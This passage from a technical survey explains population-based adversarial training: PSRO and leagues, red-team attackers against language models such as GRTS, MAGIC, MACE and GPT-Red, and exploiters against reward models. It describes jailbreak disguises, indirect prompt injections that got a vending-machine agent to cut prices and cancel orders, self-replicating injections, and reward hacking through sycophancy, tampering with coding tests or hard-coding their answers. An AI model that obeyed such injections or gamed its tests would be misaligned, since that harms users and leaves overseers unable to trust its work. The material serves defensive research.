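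Lanctot and colleagues had already proposed a faster, parallel version of PSRO that fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once. Each policy learns against slightly outdated copies of the others and updates its mixture from the games it plays, so the method doesn't need to store the full payoff table, but it only approximates PSRO. Other variants start each new policy from an earlier one or use a single network for the whole population. This avoids relearning basic skills, but the shared starting point can narrow the range of attacks the policies find.

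### A test of PSRO and league training

Zihan Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, also tested PSRO in the *Street Fighter II* experiment in which new exploiters beat league-trained agents 94% of the time. Both players controlled the same character, Ryu. The experiment used separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen, and all the population methods started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. The exploiters faced the highest-rated agent from each method.

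| Training method | Millions of steps, left / right | Exploiter's win rate against left agent | Exploiter's win rate against right agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 99% | 99% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 96% | 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 100% | 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 97% | 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 94% | 94% |

The league and PSRO agents were only slightly harder to exploit than the starting policy, whereas an equilibrium policy would hold its opponent to a win rate of about 50% in this game. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using low kicks at the right moment.

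Neither the league nor PSRO did clearly better. PSRO's right agent did better than the league's and its left agent did worse, but each method was run with three seeds, and standard deviations were as high as five percentage points. The league also used almost four times as many steps. Independent learning, in which two agents train against each other's current versions, did about as well as either method with far less training. The league's left agent was much stronger than PSRO's in ordinary matches, with a rating of 1,682 compared with 1,262, but it was hardly less exploitable.

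This was a particularly hard test for PSRO because the exploiter faced one policy rather than the mixture PSRO is designed to produce. As in the invented table, a mixture of the agents might be much safer than any one of them, but the thesis doesn't test this. The training reward also broke the zero-sum assumption, because by default it counted damage dealt three times as heavily as damage received. The experiment is good evidence that a policy from a PSRO population can remain highly exploitable, but weak evidence about how exploitable the mixture is.

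### Policies and environments written as code

The exploiter in a PSRO loop can be a program instead of a neural network. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each best response as readable code, so a developer can inspect the strategy directly rather than guess it from recorded games.

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, use GPT-5.2 to write both sides of the game in Python. One side writes policies for navigating mazes, moving around obstacles or driving a simulated car. The other writes environments in which those policies fail. In each round:

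1. The language model writes several modified versions of the latest policy, and COvolve keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. COvolve tests every policy in every environment, using the average over 100 attempts as the table entry.
3. It solves the table for the mixture of policies with the best worst-case success rate.
4. The language model writes several new environments, and COvolve adds the one where that mixture does worst.

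Only the environment side trains against a mixture. Each new policy trains against a single environment, and the equilibrium then combines it with older policies, which is enough to reduce forgetting. The newest policy often did worse in earlier environments, but the mixture maintained its performance across the whole collection. Each attempt uses one policy drawn from the mixture, so an older specialist can still be used without training the newest policy to match its skills.

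Sygkounas and colleagues also tested the policies in standard environments that hadn't appeared in training. In a driving town, the equilibrium mixture averaged 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the newest policy and 0.13 for equal weights on all policies. In three mazes, both the equilibrium mixture and the newest policy scored a perfect 1.00, while equal weights scored between 0.62 and 0.86. These results are strong evidence against using equal weights but weaker evidence for preferring the equilibrium mixture to the newest policy, especially as they come from only two runs.

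An environment writer that is rewarded for making policies fail can cheat by writing a maze with no exit. COvolve prevents this with hand-written helper functions that ensure each task is feasible. These checks are part of the referee, and someone has to write new ones for each domain. They are easier to write for a maze, where a program can search for a path, than for a conversation in which it's unclear whether any good answer exists.

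### When to use a league and when to use PSRO

PSRO is the better choice when each new best response takes fairly little compute to train, the two sides have opposed payoffs, and the developer wants to know how much each addition changed the worst case. Attacks on language models can meet these conditions, and GRTS, a red-team solver, uses PSRO for them. Filling in the table can be practical in such cases. With 20 attackers and 20 defenders, adding one to each side creates 41 new pairings, so at 200 test prompts per pairing the referee has 8,200 answers to judge.

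PSRO is also easier to add to an existing project than a league is. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) uses PSRO partly because it can run as an extra layer on top of ordinary reinforcement learning software. A league needs many agents training at the same time, along with rules for matching, resetting and copying them.

But PSRO normally produces a mixture of models. To get the protection that the equilibrium is meant to provide, the developer has to keep several models available and draw one at random in a way that attackers can't predict or influence. Deploying only the strongest model gives up that protection. If the product has to be a single model, a league is more suitable because its main agent trains against the whole population.

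A league also makes more sense than PSRO when a new policy takes weeks to become competitive, as in StarCraft. PSRO would spend much of that time relearning the basics for each policy it adds, while a league's main agent keeps training without being reset. The builder can still compute an equilibrium from the league's results table from time to time. If it gives a lot of weight to an old exploiter, the main agent probably hasn't learned to handle that exploiter, and the builder can schedule more games against it.

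## Attacker populations against language models

Researchers usually call an exploiter that targets a language model an attacker or a red team. It has far more possible moves than an exploiter in StarCraft, because almost any text could be an attack.

The attacker is usually a language model that already writes well, so it can skip the basics that StarCraft agents had to learn from human games. But developers have trained most such models to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker that refuses to write attacks can't get better at writing them.

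Training a population of language models also takes a lot of compute, because every member has billions of parameters. And developers normally want to release one model rather than a mixture. Most researchers have therefore replaced the population with two models that train together, or with one model that plays both attacker and defender.

### GRTS: populations on both sides

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes GRTS, an early system with a true population on each side. GRTS used PSRO to grow a set of attackers (the red team) and a set of defenders (the blue team). As is usual in PSRO, it trained each new model by reinforcement learning against a frozen mixture of models from the other side. Every model was a chat model with 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

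Each game is a conversation with three exchanges. The opening attack comes from an existing dataset, and the attacker writes the next two. Ma and colleagues trained a toxicity model on people's safety judgments. It scores each answer above zero if the answer seems harmful and below zero if it seems safe.

The attacker's reward is the toxicity score plus a bonus for diversity. To calculate the bonus, GRTS converts each attacker's past output into an embedding, then adds up the distances between attackers. The bonus is meant to prevent mode collapse, in which attackers keep repeating a few kinds of attack. Ma and colleagues give the example of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which asked about stealing in 54.7% of its attacks and about killing in 23.1%.

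Both the attackers and the defenders improved. The success rate of the opening attacks fell from 52% to 1%, while the last attacker raised the success rate against an untrained defender from 40% to 70%. When the final populations played each other, about 10% of attacks succeeded. Total exploitability across both sides fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 in 15 rounds.

The fall is large, but 0.8 is hard to interpret because it is measured on the toxicity model's own scale, which has no fixed range. Readers can't convert it into a success rate or compare it with results from another system. GRTS also trains only approximate best responses, so the true exploitability may be higher.

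The bigger problem is that a learned toxicity model does the scoring. If the defender gives a harmful answer that the model rates as safe, the defender wins the point, and an attacker earns nothing even if it can provoke such answers reliably. An exploitability near zero therefore means that neither side can do much better by the toxicity model's scores, and it is weak evidence of how many harmful answers a person would find. Ma and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the scores become invalid when the players' text drifts too far from the toxicity model's training data. Both sides train against those scores for fifteen rounds, so their text has plenty of opportunity to drift.

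GRTS provides better evidence for the narrower point that training against one opponent gives poor protection against others. Ma and colleagues trained a defender alone against a fixed attacker until it was very safe against that attacker, with an average toxicity of −9.65. A GRTS attacker raised the same defender's average to +7.43. An attacker trained alone reached +10.02 against its fixed defender but only −6.90 against a GRTS defender. GRTS's longer training may explain part of these differences, but gaps of about 17 points are hard to dismiss.

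Ma and colleagues also found that the spread of payoffs first grew and then shrank. They take this as a sign that the game is strongly cyclic in the middle of training, and that a population is needed to get past that stage. That's possible, but the defenders also learned to stop most attacks, which would shrink the spread too.

### One attacker and one defender

Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, and the model faces only its current version, so there is no population. AdvGame, MAGIC and MACE each train two separate models together.

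In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender in turn, freezing each while the other learns. The ordinary Llama model often refused to write attacks, so they first trained the attacker on examples, including 8,800 harmful requests disguised in 20 different ways, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In later training, the attacker began to combine disguises in ways it hadn't seen, such as role-play with translation.

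Wen and colleagues also prove a stronger version of Self-RedTeam's safety theorem. The original theorem bounds only the defender's average score on each prompt, so good answers could offset an occasional unsafe one. They instead assume the defender gives a best response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. If the defender can always refuse safely, a best response never includes an answer that scores worse than the refusal. Every answer the defender might give is then safe, although the original theorem's caveats about the reward model and reaching an equilibrium still apply.

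MAGIC cut the attack success rate on the WildGuardTest benchmark from 36.5% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam. This result may overstate the improvement, because the safety classifier that judged the test, Qwen3Guard, also supplied MAGIC's training reward. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in other tests. The table compares the two judges by the percentage of undisguised HarmBench requests that drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B.

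| Training | Judged by Qwen3Guard | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7 | 19.4 |
| MAGIC | 1.9 | 13.4 |

The two judges give similar results for the original model but different results for the trained ones. MAGIC may have learned to pass Qwen3Guard in particular, but that can't be the full explanation, because Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap and its standard version trained with a different classifier, WildGuard. Perhaps both classifiers miss some of the same harmful answers, or GPT-4o is too strict about the kinds of answers that safety training produces. Other settings may also have differed between the tests. MAGIC beats Self-RedTeam under both judges, which is more convincing than the 2.3% figure.

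Liu and colleagues also tested whether Self-RedTeam had only learned to satisfy its training judge. When they trained with Qwen3Guard and evaluated with WildGuard, the model did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the version trained with WildGuard. It also improved on benchmarks that come with their own labels. The whole gain is therefore unlikely to come from satisfying the training judge, although the GPT-4o results suggest that classifiers can overstate the gain.

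In MACE, the other system with separate models, the attacker uses a tree search. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (Li and Song, 2027) describes the system, which was first released in 2025 as ACE-Safety. Each branch rewrites a harmful request in one of eight broad ways, and the search can apply up to eight rewrites in a row. It evaluates at most 50 candidates per request. Training gives more weight to successes that are rare or take many steps, so the models learn more from attacks that are hard to find.

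MACE also keeps old attacks in its training data only until the updated defender can stop them. Each round uses these unsolved attacks, current games, and games between the latest attacker and the previous defender. If a weakness came back after MACE had dropped the attack, the defender would practise against it again only if the current attacker happened to rediscover it.

Three standard attack methods had an average success rate of 8.8% against MACE's defenders across four small models, compared with 65.1% against the undefended models and 11.9% against the best earlier defence. Li and Song calculate this rate by averaging the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase and the share that GPT-4o judged harmful. When they tested the final attacker against the final defender on new requests, the rate was 17.5%, about twice as high, so testing with standard attacks alone would have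 understated the defender's vulnerability.

### What happens when one side stops learning

Freezing the defender mostly reduces the variety of attacks. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort attacks into 35 tactics. When the attacker trained alone against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The attacker trained alone also became less faithful to the requests it was supposed to disguise. It kept their original intent only about 60% of the time, so its high success rate came partly from changing the task.

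Liu and colleagues also call the self-play attacks novel, because their wording was much harder for the original model to predict. This is weaker evidence of novelty, since awkward text is also hard to predict.

*Active Attacks* (2025) periodically retrains the target on the attacks found so far. Those attacks then stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to look for others. In cross-attacks between this method and GFlowNets, the previous best method, it raised the success rate from 0.07% to 31.28% with only 6% more computation.

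The effect of freezing the attacker is less consistent. Liu and colleagues trained one version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model against fixed attacks and another with self-play. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 51.4% of the time against the first and 27.2% against the second. When they mixed in ordinary training examples to protect the model's conversational ability, the gap narrowed, with success rates of 50.5% and 37.2%.

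Li and Song report that freezing MACE's attacker raised the attack success rate against the defender by 12.8%. Their wording could mean a relative increase from the 8.8% average, to about 9.9%, or an increase of 12.8 percentage points, to 21.6%.

In MAGIC, a frozen attacker actually produced a defender that stopped more attacks:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
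|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 23.5% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 33.2% |

The first two columns use WildJailbreak, where the harmless requests resemble attacks. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo.

Training against the frozen attacker gave somewhat stronger protection, as the first column shows, but the resulting defender refused more harmless requests and gave much worse answers than the one trained against a learning attacker. One plausible explanation is that a fixed set of attacks lets the defender learn to react to surface signs of an attack, while a changing attacker makes such shortcuts less useful. At least for this model, training against a learning attacker gave a better balance between safety and usefulness.

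The trained defenders were still vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages. X-Teaming, an automated multi-message attack, succeeded 62–80% of the time against three Self-RedTeam models, down from 76–88%. Wen and colleagues ran a version that counts a success if any of ten strategies works, and it broke MAGIC's defender in 85.4% of cases, compared with 94.9% for the original model. The defenders had little practice against such attacks because Self-RedTeam's attacker writes one message at a time and MAGIC's warm-up examples did not cover longer conversations.

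### GPT-Red: one attacker and many defenders

Many language models now work as agents that read email, browse the web and edit files. A user can attack an agent by trying to override the developer's instructions, which is called direct prompt injection. Someone who can't talk to the agent can still plant instructions in something it reads (indirect prompt injection). *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together for tool-using agents, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

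OpenAI's GPT-Red works on a far larger scale and has a different structure, with one attacker and a population of defenders. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started the attacker from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. No published safety training run had been larger. The training loop works as follows:

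1. The system draws a task and a defender.
2. It picks a place where the attacker may insert something, such as the body of an email, and sets a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
3. The attacker writes a draft and tries it on the defender. It sees what the defender did, along with feedback from judge models, and can revise the draft many times.
4. The attacker submits a final version. If it breaks the rules, the attacker gets a reward of zero.
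5. The system inserts a valid attack into the task and lets the defender continue.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. The system updates both models.

Step 3 imitates how human red-teamers work. In a test with an untrained attacker, repeatedly revising an attack succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts. GPT-Red also has a terminal, so it can write a program that tests dozens of variants at once.

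The attacker's and defender's payoffs usually aren't exact opposites, because the defender also has to complete its task. A defender that stopped working whenever it saw something suspicious would block the attacker but lose reward.

### Keeping the attacks valid

An attacker that could change anything would win easily and teach the defender nothing useful, so GPT-Red can edit only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. This is roughly what an outsider might control. Programs and language models reject attacks that are in the wrong format, and sometimes those that are too long. If the attacker replaces a document with an image, the image must keep the facts the defender needs for its task.

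Wallace and colleagues added two more filters for attempts to get harmful content out of the defender. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a simple change, such as a translation. The other rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation.

Wallace and colleagues' evidence that these checks work is qualitative, and some of the attacker wins in their examples seem to result from flaws in the automatic grader. In one example, the developer's instructions prohibited certain symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in another language, and the grader counted that language's characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often use ambiguous cases like this. Training on such cases might teach a defender to handle unclear instructions more carefully, but it could also teach it to follow the grader's mistakes.

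GPT-Red also has better information than most real attackers. It can query the defender repeatedly, and it sometimes sees the full record of the defender's work and the probabilities the defender gave to each piece of text. This information helps it find weaknesses, but it also makes GPT-Red's success rate a poor estimate of how often an outsider would succeed.

### Why GPT-Red needed many defenders

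In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues added defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would beat them all.

To test the result, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders. They then replayed the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which shows that the attacker was adapting to each defender instead of using one universal attack. The test doesn't show how much of this variety came from having nine defenders, because they didn't train a matching attacker against just one. The claim that a single defender leads to collapse rests on the earlier experiments, for which they give only a description.

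In Self-RedTeam, an attacker facing one frozen defender collapsed, and letting the defender learn prevented this. The nine-defender test qualifies that lesson, because all its defenders were frozen and the attacker still developed different attacks for different targets. A varied set of frozen targets may therefore provide some of the same pressure as a defender that learns.

Training attackers against a fixed defender probably can't entirely replace training both together. When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers without updating the defender, the attackers did well mainly against that defender, did worse against others and were more prone to mode collapse. In self-play, each new version of the attacker was generally better than the last against both old and new defenders. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to stop a tactic, then recovered as the attacker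 found another.

### How GPT-Red compares with people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition on indirect prompt injection. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

Some of that lead comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack. It did much better with the tool for querying the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. In a separate set of ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, the two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled after that while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Training as an attacker therefore seems to matter most for difficult targets.

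GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised in a simulation and then used its attack on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses, and they don't claim that it is better than people in general. In the competition test, GPT-Red received the scenarios and goals, so its 84% measures how well it solves problems that people have already posed.

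### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI generated attacks with GPT-Red and included them in the training of GPT-5.6, which it released with several new results:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and types of task | The model resisted between 50% and 89% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | The model resisted all of them, after a correction for one grading error |
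| Direct injections that imitate the target's own reasoning | The model resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first two rows measure different things, which is why they seem to conflict. For one held-out test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. For other tests, they used datasets left out of training, and for one they left out software work altogether. A robustness of 50% means that half of the attacks in a deliberately difficult set still worked. The 4% figure is an average over all attempts, including poor ones.

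An average over attempts can also hide how much persistence helps an attacker. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Real attempts aren't independent, and if the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios, the chance in most of the others would be far lower. The 4% is a share of attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios where any attack worked.

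A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker that tested it. GPT-Red could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 during the test, which made the test harder than a replay of old attacks, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An exploiter trained against the finished GPT-5.6 might do much better. The same caution applies to the announcement's figure that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

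The perfect result on human attacks is encouraging because people wrote them without GPT-Red's help, but the attacks were old and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6. The held-out tests are the most informative because they show that the training generalised and that many attacks still work. These tests covered only the model. Wallace and colleagues note that OpenAI's products have further protections, so the competition test overstates how often a real attack would succeed.

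It is hard to say how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways and OpenAI had been using earlier versions of GPT-Red for several releases. The clearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against different kinds of attacker. Defenders that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and became more robust than those that faced a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could query the defender. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and didn't become more likely to refuse legitimate requests, so the gains don't seem to come from the kind of overcaution that MAGIC's frozen attacker produced.

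### Where the variety comes from

AlphaStar used many exploiters to improve a few main agents, and most of its variety came from the exploiters. GPT-Red reverses this arrangement, since it is a single exploiter facing varied defenders.

| System | Attacking side | Defending side |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Nine learning exploiters and their frozen copies | Three learning main agents and their frozen copies |
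| GRTS | A growing population | A growing population |
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | The same model |
| AdvGame, MACE and MAGIC | One model | One separate model |
| GPT-Red | One model | Many models |

An AlphaStar exploiter needs only one trick at a time, but GPT-Red has to hold all its tricks in one network and work out which to use by testing the target. OpenAI can therefore use GPT-Red against a new model without training another exploiter, and can produce varied training data with only one attacker.

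The drawback of using one attacker is that no other attacker covers what it fails to learn. GPT-Red was trained in one long run from one starting point, whereas AlphaStar's exploiters were reset regularly. Its defenders also came from OpenAI's own series of models. If they all share a weakness that GPT-Red's training never rewards it for finding, adding more defenders of the same kind won't help.

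OpenAI partly compensates for this in testing. Several of its benchmarks for direct injection use attacks from separate training runs, each of which specialised in a different kind of attack. Together, those runs act as a small population of exploiters, although OpenAI tests against their stored attacks, not the attackers themselves.

AlphaStar's main agents trained alongside their exploiters for the whole run, whereas GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red had finished learning. The attacker and the released model therefore adapt to each other about once per release. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which would then improve the next model.

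GPT-Red's developers say it has so far had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and attempts to get prohibited content. OpenAI tests some of these areas in other ways. Its system card for GPT-5.6 describes tests by human experts and outside groups, and more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many harmful requests. GPT-Red has continued to find new problems since the release. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that, in simulations, GPT-Red found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, which could then spread to other agents.

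## Exploiters against reward models

An exploiter aimed at a reward model writes bad answers and wins when the reward model gives them high scores. The attackers described so far instead write prompts that get a language model to give bad answers.

Ordinary training already rewards a language model for answers that the reward model overrates, but it's a poor way to look for the reward model's flaws. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model against a reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Only about 8% of its answers counted as successful attacks. Many of the others were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. They therefore built Adv-RM, which trains a separate exploiter to write answers that the reward model overrates.

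### Adv-RM searches for disagreement

Adv-RM uses a second reward model as its referee. Let R₁ be the target's score and R₂ the second model's, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The exploiter's payoff for an answer y is

R₁(y) − λR₂(y), if R₁(y) is above a threshold T

R₁(y) − C, otherwise

T is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and C is a penalty large enough to make any answer below the threshold worse than any answer above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the exploiter gains far more by lowering the second model's score than by raising the target's. Here are four invented answers, with λ = 10, T = 0 and C = 25:

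| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0 | 1.8 | −16 | −16 |
| Bad, and only the target overrates it | 0.5 | −2.0 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Bad, and both models mark it down | −0.5 | −3.0 | 29.5 | −25.5 |
| Bad, and both models overrate it | 2.0 | 1.8 | −16 | −16 |

Without the threshold, the exploiter would choose the third answer, which exposes no flaw in the target. The large λ keeps the exploiter from choosing an answer that both models rate favorably but to different degrees. If λ were 1, such an answer with scores of 4 and 1 would earn 3 and beat the second answer's 2.5.

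Bukharin and colleagues first tested the method with a large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained two smaller reward models on its judgments, and the exploiter attacked one of them. An attack counted as a success only if the target scored the answer above average and the large model scored it far below average. The exploiter succeeded on 93% of training prompts and on every test prompt, with four tries at each. The success rate on training prompts was 73% without a filter on the finished answers, 16% without the unequal weights and zero without the threshold.

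The filter keeps an answer only if it exceeds the threshold and the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. Smaller disagreements barely predict quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the exploiter's answers. This is also a reason not to penalise every disagreement during ordinary training, since most of the penalty would be noise.

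They then attacked three reward models that were near the top of a public ranking at the time. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded according to each judge. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the exploiter's answer and the judge preferred the other one.

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
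| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Prolonged ordinary training reached only 18% to 24%, according to the human judges. They evaluated just 50 samples per method, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The first target gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others. The 24% result is odd because Llama 405B missed most of the attacks that people recognised. Bukharin and colleagues note that adversarial answers may fool a judge model too. Here the judge and the target are both Llama models, so they may well share blind spots.

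### Retraining the reward model

The repair needs no new human labels. Adv-RM pairs each successful attack with an above-average ordinary answer to the same prompt and labels the attack as worse. It adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trains a new reward model from scratch, and then trains a new exploiter against that model.

After two rounds the attack stopped working, and Bukharin and colleagues ended the process there. The attacks weren't very varied, so this kind of exploiter may have exhausted the ones it could find. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the final language model worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to near-copies of the same few attacks.

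The retrained reward model was much harder to hack in ordinary training. Language models kept improving against it for two to three times as many steps as against a conventional one. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. But in the test with known preferences, the best language model produced at any point in training was only a little better than before, so the main benefit is that training goes wrong later. Two rounds take 672 hours of processor time, three times as much as the ordinary procedure.

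### What disagreement misses

The fourth answer in the invented table is bad, but both reward models overrate it. It gets the same scores as the good answer, so its payoff is also −16. Adv-RM actively trains the exploiter to avoid such answers, because each point the second model gives an answer lowers the payoff by ten. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss an answer if all the reward models wrongly rate it highly.

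Shared errors are probably common, because reward models tend to learn from similar data and often start from the same few language models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the best available. Problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them.

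Adv-RM's exploiter also writes more or less readable text, because it starts as an ordinary language model. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Their attacker writes a normal answer, then a fixed code turns it into nonsense by swapping every token (a word or piece of a word) for another before the reward model scores it. A high score for nonsense is always a mistake, so the attacker needs no referee and can train on the target's score alone.

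The attack targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on a newer version of RewardBench. The model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5. It gave random strings of tokens −3.4, so it doesn't give high scores to just any nonsense. After training, one version of the attack averaged 33.6 and the other 43.8. In the second version, all 800 attacks scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

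An ordinary training run is unlikely to produce text that unreadable, especially with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which this attack turned off. But the result shows that Adv-RM's starting model excluded a large class of weaknesses from the search before its exploiter began to learn.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARA, a system that uses no second reward model. ARA keeps the reward model frozen and trains an exploiter, called the Hacker, alongside a detector, called the Auditor. The Auditor takes as input the reward model's activations, the numbers the network computes just before it produces a score, rather than the answer's text.

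For each answer, the Auditor outputs A(y), its estimate of the probability that the answer is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises the average of

R(y) + λ log A(y)

minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. With λ set to 0.5, an answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine costs the Hacker only 0.05, while one that it considers 1% likely costs 2.3. The Hacker therefore has to find answers that score well and also look genuine from the inside.

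The Auditor learns to separate these answers from good ones. Its good examples are answers that people preferred, which Beigi and colleagues also checked against a measure of quality for the task. Finding bad examples is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers really are good. ARA picks out the suspicious ones with the score

S = (1 − C) × G

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does, inside the reward model's activations. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, G is (4 − 2) / (2 − 1) = 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer seems to be better in the same way as the answer people preferred, and S is only 0.2. If C is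 0.2, the high score comes from some other difference, and S is 1.6.

ARA also keeps a replay buffer of up to 1,000 past hacks, so that the Auditor trains against old hacks as well as the Hacker's current one. A hack enters the buffer only if S is high and the Auditor still classifies it as genuine. When the buffer is full, ARA removes the hacks that the Auditor now detects easily. The finished language model gamed coding tests 25.0% of the time with a buffer of 250 hacks and 18.4% of the time with a buffer of 1,000. Doubling the buffer to 2,000 brought almost no further improvement.

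In the second stage, ARA discards the Hacker, freezes the Auditor and trains a new language model on a gated reward:

gated reward = R(y) × A(y)^γ

Beigi and colleagues set γ to 2 or 3. In one test, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average score of 0.89 and exploits an average score of 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer scored 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one scored 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula makes sense only for positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

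### How well auditing works

Beigi and colleagues tested three known kinds of reward hacking. The table shows the results for sycophancy and for code gaming, in which a model tampers with visible tests or hard-codes their answers. The language model is Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
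| Plain reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA almost eliminated the increase in sycophancy while reducing helpfulness only slightly. It also cut the average answer from 341 tokens to 157. Code gaming fell by two thirds but remained nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

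Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to errors shared by its two reward models, which have the same biases from their training data. That fits the theory, and sycophancy is the sort of error that reward models share. But the fourth row suggests that better exploits explain only part of ARA's advantage. When the Hacker's examples replaced Adv-RM's, sycophancy fell by 4.5 percentage points and gaming by 4.1. Adding the Auditor reduced them by a further 6.7 and 13.9 points, so most of the improvement over Adv-RM came from detecting hacks.

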